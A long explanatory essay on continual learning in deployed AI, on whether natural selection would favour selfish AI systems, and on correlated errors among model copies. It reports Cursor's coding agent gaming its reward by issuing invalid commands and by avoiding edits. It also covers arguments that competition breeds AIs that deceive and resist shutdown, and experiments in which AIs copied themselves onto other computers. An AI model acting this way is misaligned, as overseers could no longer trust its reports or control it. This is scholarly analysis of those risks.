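Cursor's training pushes the model to make a suggestion only if users would accept it at least a quarter of the time. The method needs data from the current version, because an older version may have made choices that the new one might not make. Cursor therefore releases each update, collects users' reactions and trains again, in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

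The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came from showing fewer bad ones.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and tests the result before release. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. When it compared versions on live users, the agent's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but Cursor has many chances to add to them because it can retrain several times a day.

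Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer gave an invalid command, so it learned to avoid penalties by giving them on tasks it was likely to fail. It later learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

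Phone keyboards come closest to Hinton's picture, because the phones compute the weight changes. Google's Gboard uses McMahan and colleagues' federated averaging to train a small prediction model on what people type. The training usually runs while their phones are charging. In 2018 Google's engineers reported that a network trained this way predicted people's next words better than one trained on a server.

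Driverless fleets pool recordings instead of weight changes. Waymo's engineers train new software centrally on what its cars record, test it in simulation and send it to the fleet. A car that meets an unusual obstacle doesn't retrain itself on the road. We can't tell from better driving over the years how much the pooling contributed, because engineers also improve the sensors, maps and simulations.

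### Why new learning overwrites old skills

Cursor can update its models safely partly because each update draws on a huge number of users. Training on one user's experience at a time is much harder, because learning something new can make a model wrong about things it previously got right. For example, consider a model that adds up two weighted inputs, like the one that illustrated subliminal learning. Both weights are 1, so the input (1, 1) gives 2, which is correct. The model is then trained to give 3 for (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on this input, so training changes only the first weight, raising it to 3. The input (1, 1) now gives 4 instead of 2.

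Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer for both inputs, and training on both examples together would find them. Pretraining similarly mixes many kinds of text in each batch. After release, new experience arrives in no planned order. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount to rehearse grows as the model learns more.

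Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a thousand trivia facts, one after another, then tested it on a different set of general-knowledge questions. Its score on these questions fell by 89 per cent when the training could change all the weights, and by 71 per cent when it could change only a small add-on.

Their remedy was to replace part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, of which the model uses only a few for each token. For each new fact, they changed only the 500 slots that were most specific to it. They scored each slot by its share of the current use, multiplied by

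log((*B* + 1)/(*b* + 1)),

where *B* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and *b* is how many of those batches used the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that all of them used scores log(1) = 0, so the procedure protects it. For a slot that only nine used, the factor is about 4.6. This cut the loss to 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added such memories to models that had already been pretrained and again found little forgetting.

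A model also retains earlier facts better when its training data words each fact in varied ways. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model 20 invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model could then answer 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts if they had taught each fact by repeating one statement, and 46 per cent if they had used 24 varied examples per fact.

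Retention of a fact depended mainly on how they taught the facts that came after it and, surprisingly, little on how they had taught the fact itself. In a test with ten later facts, teaching those facts with varied examples raised retention of the original fact by 38 percentage points. The model also kept some of what it could no longer use. When it failed every question about a fact taught by repetition, it typically still kept 69 per cent of the increase in probability that training had given to a plain statement of that fact.

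Even 46 per cent accuracy after 20 facts is poor for a system meant to keep learning throughout its deployment. The original model answered 91 per cent of questions correctly when the relevant fact was in its prompt, although the marking was more lenient. This helps explain why developers rely on stored notes.

Skills have proved easier to accumulate than isolated facts. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used one model as both teacher and student, but showed only the teacher a worked example. The student wrote an answer, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. On one test of using software tools, seeing a worked example raised the model's success rate from 42 to 100 per cent, so the student could learn from the teacher.

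The method changes the model less than ordinary training does, because the student learns from its own answers and the teacher is the same model given more information. One model learned scientific reasoning, tool use and medical reasoning in turn and kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary training, its score on each task fell once it started learning another.

No method has done best at everything. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same model with 8 billion weights. Only a version of self-distillation finished a sequence of three unrelated tasks with every score at or above its starting level. But a system that has to keep up with the world also needs to discard outdated facts, and distillation was slow to replace them in tests using changes to Wikipedia between monthly snapshots. Reinforcement learning handled those changes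 best, though errors in the reward easily disrupted it.

Continual learning is already useful in narrower jobs. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested it on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. Models had to predict maintenance needs for new configurations without getting worse on old ones. Continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary retraining on the new data.

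### Bad lessons, safety tests and private data

A model that learns from its users also has to judge which of its attempts are worth learning from. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports 127 simulations, some covering a year, in which a small model did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. When the model judged its own work, it improved and then got worse.

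Users' reactions were hard to learn from because people are polite. One version of the judge counted remarks like "thank you for trying" as approval, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed after the first night's training. With a better judge, four out of five models stayed close to the ideal for two weeks, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of the self-judging models. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked, and four-fifths of the attempts the model learned from were failures for which customers had thanked it.

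These users meant no harm, but someone who wanted to corrupt a model could deliberately praise bad answers, and a group could do so from thousands of accounts. Large batches dilute one person's influence but offer less protection against a coordinated group. Frequent updates would also leave less time to notice the attack before every copy received the altered weights.

Safety testing assumes the model people use is the one the testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argues that this assumption fails when a model keeps learning while people use it. A company that released a new version every five hours would produce about 1,750 a year. Cursor runs automatic tests on each update to catch serious declines, but a thorough search for dangerous abilities can take much longer than five hours.

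Private data is another obstacle, because a model that learned from one company's files might reveal them to a competitor. Sending weight changes instead of text reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the changes are calculated from the text and can reveal parts of it. Dubois described permissions and privacy as major hurdles inside companies. But he added that developers haven't solved continual learning even for a single user, where those hurdles are much lower, so privacy can't be the main reason for the delay.

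### How soon this might change

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any model of it, so even a very good model is only an approximation and has to adjust to whichever part of the world it is in.

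Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills, "totally curable". In his proposed cure, the system learns a separate step size for each weight, so most weights barely move when a new example arrives. It also keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety that a network starts with. Javed said that developers couldn't apply this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from the start. The two hope to make it work in the next couple of years, so it has yet to be tested on a large language model.

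Javed accepts that Cursor's products are examples of continual learning but considers them inefficient. A user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others, and Javed would prefer to teach a version of his own. Separate versions would help individual users but make pooling harder. After months of learning separately, the copies would no longer be identical, and merging them could cancel much of what each had learned. Continual learning alone would therefore not produce the collective mind Hinton describes.

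Dubois is also optimistic, though the delay puzzles him. When ChatGPT appeared, he and his friends expected OpenAI to solve the problem quickly because it had the data, users and models. More than three years later, he said, no one had fully solved it, but he believed that enough resources would. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that recent techniques could bring continual learning soon if they work at larger scale, and warns that much safety research assumes fixed weights.

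Developers may also need to change how they pretrain. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that the model with the lowest pretraining loss, which compresses text best, isn't always the one that performs best after further training. Pulling the weights more strongly towards zero during pretraining improved later learning.

### Sharing notes and internal states

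Copies with fixed weights can still share what they find out. The table sorts the main methods by what the other copies receive.

| Method | What other copies receive | Do their weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient sharing before release | Averaged gradients | Yes, at every step |
| Phone keyboards | Averaged weight changes | Yes, at each update |
| Cursor's Tab and Composer | Weights retrained on users' reactions | Yes, within hours |
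| Chatbots and driverless fleets | Weights retrained on selected records | Yes, at the next release |
| Notes, files and messages among agents | Text | No |
| Saved internal states | Numbers computed while reading | No |

Teams of AI agents share what they learn mainly through text. One agent might discover that a program fails unless two files load in a certain order, and record this in shared notes that other agents can read before starting work. A model from a different developer can also use the notes, though it could not use a gradient. But an agent has to read the notes again for each new task, and they take up part of the limited amount of text it can consider at once.

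Text can work well for this purpose. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested agents on chains of tasks in which each action changed the conditions for the next. Agents that kept a written playbook of lessons and agents whose weights were retrained both did better than the unaided model at every chain length. Both still failed more often as the chains grew longer.

Forgetting can also happen with written instructions. In the same study, a method that repeatedly rewrote the model's prompt raised its score on financial questions by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the method rewrote the prompt for biology. This should be easier to prevent than forgetting in weights, since a team can keep the old prompt and use it for financial questions.

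Agents also read such notes far faster than people can, and a thousand of them can read the same notes at once. Unlike people, though, agents retain nothing from the notes after the task ends except what someone has saved.

Copies with the same weights can also exchange internal states. As a model reads, each layer computes numbers that the model uses to process later tokens. If one copy saves these numbers, another can load them and continue as if it had read the text itself. In a model with 36 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, the saved numbers take up about 150 kilobytes per token, or about 1.5 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens of notes. The text itself takes up about 40 kilobytes. As with gradients, the larger message adds no information but saves the receiver the work of processing the text.

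A method called Cartridges trains a small, reusable component to stand in for a long text, without changing the model's own weights. In the comparison of eight methods, it reduced the computing resources needed to use long texts but did little to help the model learn new tasks.

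## Whether copying and sharing win out under selection

If continual learning comes to work well, every copy of a model could soon have whatever any copy learned on the job. Digital minds would then learn much faster than people. In October 2023, Hinton told a Toronto audience that his best guess was that digital minds will take over, and that humanity is probably "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence, the University of Toronto reported.

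A kind of mind that learns faster than others won't necessarily take over, because it may multiply more slowly or die out sooner. Bacteria multiply much faster than people but learn far less. Horseshoe crabs learn very little, yet they have existed for more than a thousand times as long as our species. Whether fast learners also become numerous and last is a question about selection, which biologists have a theory of.

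### What selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and the differences must affect how many offspring an individual leaves. These conditions don't require genes or even life. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three.

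| Condition | Animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Developers change the design, data and training, and users adapt the result |
| Inheritance | Genes, which don't contain what the parents learned | Weights, which do contain what the model learned, as well as reused code and data |
| Differences in reproduction | Some animals leave more young than others | Developers and customers run more copies of some models, and rivals imitate them |

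The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of selection, separates two ways in which a population can change. If individual *i* has a trait of value *zᵢ* and leaves *wᵢ* copies, the average value of the trait changes by

Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *w̄* is the average number of copies, E means the average over all parents, and Δ*z* is the difference between a parent and its copies. The first term is the effect of selection. Suppose two models score 40 and 60 on some skill, and customers want one copy of the weaker model and three of the stronger. The average score rises from 50 to 55. The second term is the effect of changes between parent and copy. If each model also gains 10 points from learning before anyone copies it, the average reaches 65.

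For a skill that an animal learned, the second term is zero unless the animal teaches it to its offspring, but for an AI system the second term can be larger than the first. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary add that evolving AI systems could improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

Copies that share gradients and average their changes end up identical, so selection has no differences to act on, yet the whole population improves. Sharing is therefore an alternative to selection among copies, and each works best under different conditions.

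Fast copying also contributes less to evolution than its speed suggests. Hendrycks points out that copying a large model takes minutes, while producing a human adult takes nine months of pregnancy and about 20 years of upbringing. But exact copies add no variation. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, call most computer viruses a marginal case of natural selection because they reproduce without mutating. In AI, most new variants come from deliberate changes, which take time to make and test. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, but even at Cursor's rate of a new version every five hours, 80 years would produce only about 140,000 versions. Systems that rewrote their own code could go faster, but they would still have to find out which changes were improvements.

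### What selection acts on

A single running copy is unlikely to be the unit that evolves, because it usually stops when its task is done and leaves nothing behind unless someone saves what it learned. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's view that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that struggle to survive. Boudry concludes that once a language model is in use, its future spread doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives anyone.

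When a product retrains on its users, a behavior can spread to later versions even if no copy has anything to gain from it. Cursor's coding agent, for example, learned to give invalid commands, and this behavior spread because it let the agent avoid a penalty. A habit of deceiving users could spread in the same way if it earned better ratings.

The weights are a better candidate, though an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, stored notes and tools, all of which someone can copy and alter. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose asking of any AI system whether it can "become a lineage". They would check for five properties:

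1. It can start new instances of itself without human help.
2. Changes to its instructions, memory, tools or weights carry over to later versions.
3. Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
4. Something favours some variants over others, whether test scores, sales or escape from detection.
5. It can act on the outside world, for example by using a browser or renting servers.

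An ordinary chatbot with fixed weights has at most a few of these. An agent that rewrote its own instructions, kept the versions that scored best and rented servers to run them would have all five.

A group of copies can also act as a unit. Biologists explain the self-sacrifice of worker ants with Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is how much the relative gains and *c* is how much the helper loses. Human full siblings have an *r* of 0.5. Exact copies have an *r* of 1, so selection would favour copies that accept their own deletion whenever the other copies gain more than the deleted ones lose. Copies of one model should therefore cooperate as readily as the cells of a body.

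Hendrycks uses kin selection to argue that AIs will favour one another over people, but it applies only to copies of one model. Two companies' models have different weights, so neither spreads its own by helping the other.

Companies have the same reason not to share with one another. A company loses nothing by merging gradients from its own copies, but it would give away its lead by sending them to a rival. The collective mind that Hinton describes would therefore probably be several collectives, each with an owner. Some knowledge still spreads between companies because they publish weights and imitate one another's designs. Boudry and Friederich note that this mixes lineages, as when bacteria swap genes, and makes the process less like textbook evolution.

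In today's markets, the competitor is usually a company made up of people, chips and weights. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual? (2025)* suggests that humans and AI could grow so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination. Something similar happened with mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy, whose ancestors were free-living bacteria. It makes little sense to ask whether mitochondria or their host cells won. But *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* separates changes in how information is stored and passed on from changes that also create a new unit of selection. Weight sharing is a new way to pass on information, but it doesn't follow that people and AI have become one unit, and at present people can still reproduce without AI.

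### The case for a lasting advantage

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital intelligence has over biological intelligence. The table's right-hand column shows which kind of advantage each one mainly supports.

| What digital systems can do | Mainly helps them to |
|---|---|
| Take in and produce information at high speed | Learn faster |
| Speed up their internal processing, or do more of it in parallel | Learn faster |
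| Hold more in working memory and memorise more | Learn faster |
| Share experiences and averaged gradients | Learn faster |
| Copy themselves exactly, including their memories | Multiply faster and survive as backups |
| Move to different hardware | Persist longer |

Genewein and colleagues point out that all six advantages grow with computing power, while brains stay as they are. They estimate that the effective supply of computing grows about tenfold a year, from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). After ten more years at that rate, developers could run 10 billion AI instances for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. They call each of these factors uncertain, and spending can't keep growing at that rate indefinitely.

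Some estimates of digital speed need more caution, because each basic operation on a chip does very little. Hendrycks writes that microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI could have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second of ours. But a model that uses a trillion weights for each token has to do about two trillion operations to produce a fragment of a word.

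Genewein and colleagues also think it plausible that the cultural evolution of superintelligent AI would eventually be much faster than ours, which has to pass through language. They describe three ways AI could improve itself. AI systems can change their own code and designs, as genes change in biology. They can build up texts, tools and proofs for later systems to use or train on, as culture does. They can also divide work among specialists, as economies do. People can hardly alter their genes, so most of our recent gains have come from culture and the division of labour. AI could use all three routes at once.

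The evidence for the third is weak so far. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's teams of agents is often superficial, because the members are usually copies of one general model with different instructions. The teams gain mostly by working in parallel.

These arguments are strongest on learning. The best source on how digital minds could multiply is Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), a draft mainly about what people would owe to such minds. They argue that once digital minds earn enough to pay for their own hardware, their numbers could grow exponentially until something else runs short. The human population took 48 years to double from 4 billion to 8 billion. If digital minds doubled every year, a single mind could become more than 8 billion in 33 years.

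Shulman and Bostrom also explain how this could threaten people without hostility. Suppose a digital worker costs $2 an hour to run, including hardware, and does a job as well as a person. As long as the job pays more than $2, someone can profit by running another copy, so the wage falls towards $2. A person can't live on that wage, because even though a brain needs very little power, a person also needs food and a home. This fills a gap in Hendrycks's argument, which treats automation as a sign that selection favours AIs over humans. People can still have children after losing a job to software, but they might not if they lose every way to earn a living. Those who own property or receive a share of the machines' income could still live well, so the outcome depends on ownership and taxation as well as on copying speed.

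Fast copying also endangers digital minds, because when a better edition appears, owners can delete an older mind and immediately run the new one on the same hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make such replacements very frequent. A population could therefore grow enormously even though most of its members had short lives, and a whole line of models could disappear in an afternoon.

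### Whether competition would make AIs selfish

Hendrycks argues that selection will make AIs selfish as well as numerous. He uses "selfish" to mean only that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, as a cuckoo does without malice. If one company's agent must never break the law while a rival's must only avoid getting caught, the rival's agent has all the same options and a few more, so it should usually earn more, and other companies will copy it. Over many rounds, agents that deceive people, gather resources and resist being switched off become common, even if nobody wanted those traits.

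Reciprocity would protect people only while they had something to offer. Hendrycks compares our position to that of ravens, which people rarely cooperate with because ravens can do little for them.

According to Noema, Hinton similarly expects competition between superintelligences to work like survival of the fittest, with the one that grabs the most resources becoming the smartest. The University of Oxford's report on one of his lectures, *We Might Be Doomed, but It's Not a New Idea*, also lists this competition among the threats he described. Yet in the abstract that summarises his main argument, Hinton writes that digital minds should be "less susceptible to religion and wars" because they are immortal and did not evolve.

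The two views are compatible if one describes how digital minds start out and the other what competition could turn them into. *Instrumental succession* likewise warns against expecting engineered systems to behave like organisms, whose goals all developed in the service of reproduction. But a mind that didn't evolve stays free of evolved drives only until selection starts to act on it. Hinton's reassurance also has a more immediate problem, because language models learn by compressing text that evolved beings wrote, including a great deal about religion and war.

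### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders choose which dogs have puppies. For many breeds, they chose obedient dogs and killed or sterilised those that bit people, so selection produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

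Boudry and Friederich argue that the important factor is who controls reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it was not the offspring of a GPT-4 that had competed with other models in the wild. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree that this could be a grave danger. They add that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for killing.

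Competition between companies doesn't have to favour dangerous products either. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. The comparison with AI holds where customers can tell that something has gone wrong. A plane crash is public, but an AI's flattery and hidden mistakes can go unnoticed, as the agent's failures did in Kongsilp's customer-service test. Hendrycks likewise lists being useful and only appearing useful as separate traits that could help an AI spread.

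A computer scientist and two biologists joined the dispute in 2026 with a paper in the journal *PNAS*. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises by itself in an open environment. Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, is an example of the second. Parasites evolved in it, followed by parasites of those parasites, all confined to the computers that ran the experiment.

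Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a language model rewrites a coding agent, tests the new version and adds it to an archive from which later versions descend. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that this is still selective breeding because people chose the tests. He also quotes and answers Müller and colleagues' main objections.

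The most important objection is that breeders change cattle and maize in ways that don't affect who is in control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which is what keeps people in charge of their animals. Boudry answers that decades of selection made chess computers far better than any grandmaster and no harder to control. The example is weak, because a chess program can act only on a chessboard, whereas companies want agents that can use computers and spend money. It shows that a system can be very able without wanting to dominate, but not that an able agent with badly chosen goals would stay easy to control.

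Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls breeding centrally once developers publish a model's weights, since anyone can then alter and copy them. Boudry replies that thousands of separate farmers and dog owners also bred in different directions, and that this variety makes it less likely that all AIs become selfish. He has the stronger argument about blind selection, but it offers little reassurance about safety, because if users breed many kinds of agent, one dangerous kind may be enough to cause serious harm.

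In a further exchange in July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and in which they broke into other computers to do so. Boudry replied that farmers bred animals for millennia without understanding genetics. He grants the risk of judging only by behaviour but doesn't think it makes selection blind. The copying experiments are harder to dismiss, because they bear directly on the test that he and Friederich proposed. A system that can copy itself without permission has the means to leave human control, even if its breeders never selected it for that.

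Both sides agree that feral AIs would be hard to eradicate. Suppose 100 of a million stray copies have an inherited change that lets them escape a clean-up, which deletes 99.9 per cent of the others. About 1,000 ordinary copies and 100 resistant ones survive, so the resistant share rises from 0.01 to 9 per cent. If the survivors multiply, a second clean-up raises it to 99 per cent. Antibiotics produce resistant bacteria in the same way. Exact copies have no inherited differences, so resistance can't spread among them like this, and a single attack might delete them all.

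Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He thinks obedient AIs would help to hunt down feral ones, and adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But he concedes that humans helped drive many large animals to extinction, and intelligent newcomers resemble those humans more than parasites. He still argues that the large animals, unlike us, had no intelligent allies. The outcome then depends on whether the obedient AIs stay at least as capable as the feral ones.

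### What people share already

People can't merge their brains, but they have long pooled their knowledge. Together they make billions of computer chips, though no one person knows how to make one from raw materials. Following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, Boudry and Friederich credit our dominance over stronger and faster animals to collective intelligence. Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna describe societies as collective brains. They think innovation depends less on rare geniuses than on how many people exchange ideas and how accurately they learn from one another.

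A group of copies should therefore be compared with a society rather than with one person. A thousand fast-reading copies might take in 30 million bits of new information a second. If one in ten of the world's 8 billion people is learning something at any moment, at 10 bits a second each, humanity takes in 8 billion bits a second. Much of that is repetition, since millions of children learn the same multiplication tables, and no one person ends up with all of it. Digital minds have the advantage when a problem requires one mind to know law, chemistry and Portuguese, but less of an advantage when specialists can each do a part and pass on the results. A much larger group of copies would take in more than humanity does, though each additional copy would add less.

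People can also use what AIs learn without learning it themselves. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. Once installed, the repairs protect users who could never have found the flaws. When AI learns faster, people can do more with it, so faster learning doesn't have to widen the gap between people and AI.

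How long this lasts depends on whether people still add anything. Genewein and colleagues consider, but don't adopt, a definition of superintelligence as a system that performs just as well alone as with a large group of humans. Until AI reaches that point, a company that keeps people can beat one that relies on AI alone, provided their contribution is worth what they cost. After that, Hendrycks expects AI-only groups to do better than mixed ones, which he compares to a jury of adults and toddlers. Genewein and colleagues reply that people are still needed to direct AI towards results that people find worthwhile. People therefore keep a role as customers and owners, but only while they control what the AIs produce.

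### What digital minds need in order to last

Stored weights can outlive any one machine, but to run them, someone has to make compatible chips, supply electricity and replace parts that fail. Chip factories in turn depend on suppliers in many countries. No data centre can yet build another one, whereas people and bacteria can build their successors out of food.

This dependence limits all three kinds of advantage. Genewein and colleagues note that faster thinking can't speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit, and that even a digital researcher has to wait for experiments to finish. Copies can multiply only as fast as factories build machines to run them, and a war or long blackout could stop every copy at once, even if people survived it.

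People also have something to offer, in Hendrycks's terms, as long as human workers run the mines, factories and power stations, because an AI that harmed them would endanger its own supply of hardware. Robots that could do all of that work would remove this protection, so how long people stay in control may depend more on progress in robotics than on further gains in how fast copies learn.

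## What a population of identical copies loses

Identical copies of a model can fail together even when their machines are working. If a mistake comes from the weights, every copy is prone to it. Copies are therefore poor at catching one another's errors, and one bad update can affect everyone who uses the model.

### What agreement among copies is worth

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4 per cent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Three identical judges that always agree are still right 80 per cent of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves more generally that the gain from voting disappears as models' errors become perfectly correlated.

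A unanimous verdict from identical judges is also weaker evidence. The three independent judges all give the wrong answer only 0.8 per cent of the time, so when they agree they are right 98.5 per cent of the time. The identical judges always agree, and they are right 80 per cent of the time.

Copies of a language model can answer the same question differently because the model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probabilities. If each copy has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority of 101 copies will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if the chance is 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. With enough votes, a majority corrects occasional random errors but makes an error nearly certain if each copy is more likely than not to make it. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory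 Tasks* (2026) explains that adding votes brings accuracy closer to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

That share can be low even when a model answers consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers from the same model to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. On 77 per cent of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time. Its most common answer was wrong on 48 per cent of those questions. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but about as accurate.

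Statisticians convert a group of correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones with the formula

effective votes = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *N* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.80 among repeated answers from one model and 0.42 among different models of similar accuracy. The table applies the formula to those figures.

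| Judges | Effective votes from 3 | From 9 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 9 | none |
| Different models (*ρ* = 0.42) | 1.63 | 2.06 | 2.38 |
| Copies of one model (*ρ* = 0.80) | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

On these figures, three different models are worth more than any number of copies of one, but the formula is only a rough guide to accuracy. In Chen's direct comparison, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. Mixing models can also reduce accuracy when they aren't equally good. Among 455 trios drawn from 15 models, the majority vote on hard exam questions was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member.

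Shared errors matter much less when someone can check the answer. If each attempt at a programming task has a 10 per cent chance of passing a reliable test, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 copies will pass, and the test shows which. But the test has to come from a source other than the copies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that if one model writes a program, defends it and tests it, the model is likely to overlook the same flaws in all three roles.

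### Different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies also make overlapping errors, which limits the obvious remedy of using several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
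|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Closely related models were far more alike than the average pair. Two Meta models, one of which adds vision to an earlier language model, gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Models from the same company also agreed more often than models from different companies. But more accurate models made more similar mistakes even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design, so mistakes may become more alike as models improve. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

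Different models can still be much better than copies. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms with the same vacancy, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used one model, they would pick the same people and leave 75 per cent without an interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got no interview. If the firms had picked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would have got none (0.75²⁰). Random choice isn't ideal, though, because some applicants don't suit the job.

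Several studies from 2026 measured how independent different models' errors are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, compared with 5.79 for human judges. The panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8, although independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the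 time and the best single model 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

A checker from another company may add little protection. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, the share that both accept is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their judgments of those claims. With *p* at 20 per cent, two identical models would both accept 20 per cent of false claims and two independent ones 4 per cent. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which by this formula lowers the share from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. The share they measured fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one way of reading the models' judgments and rose slightly with another. A more accurate checker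 can help more than an unrelated one.

How bad these numbers look depends on what they are compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that nobody can say models agree "too much" without first deciding how much agreement to expect. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models. But when Kohli adjusted for the difficulty of each item, that explained only about 7 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges on the main set of questions.

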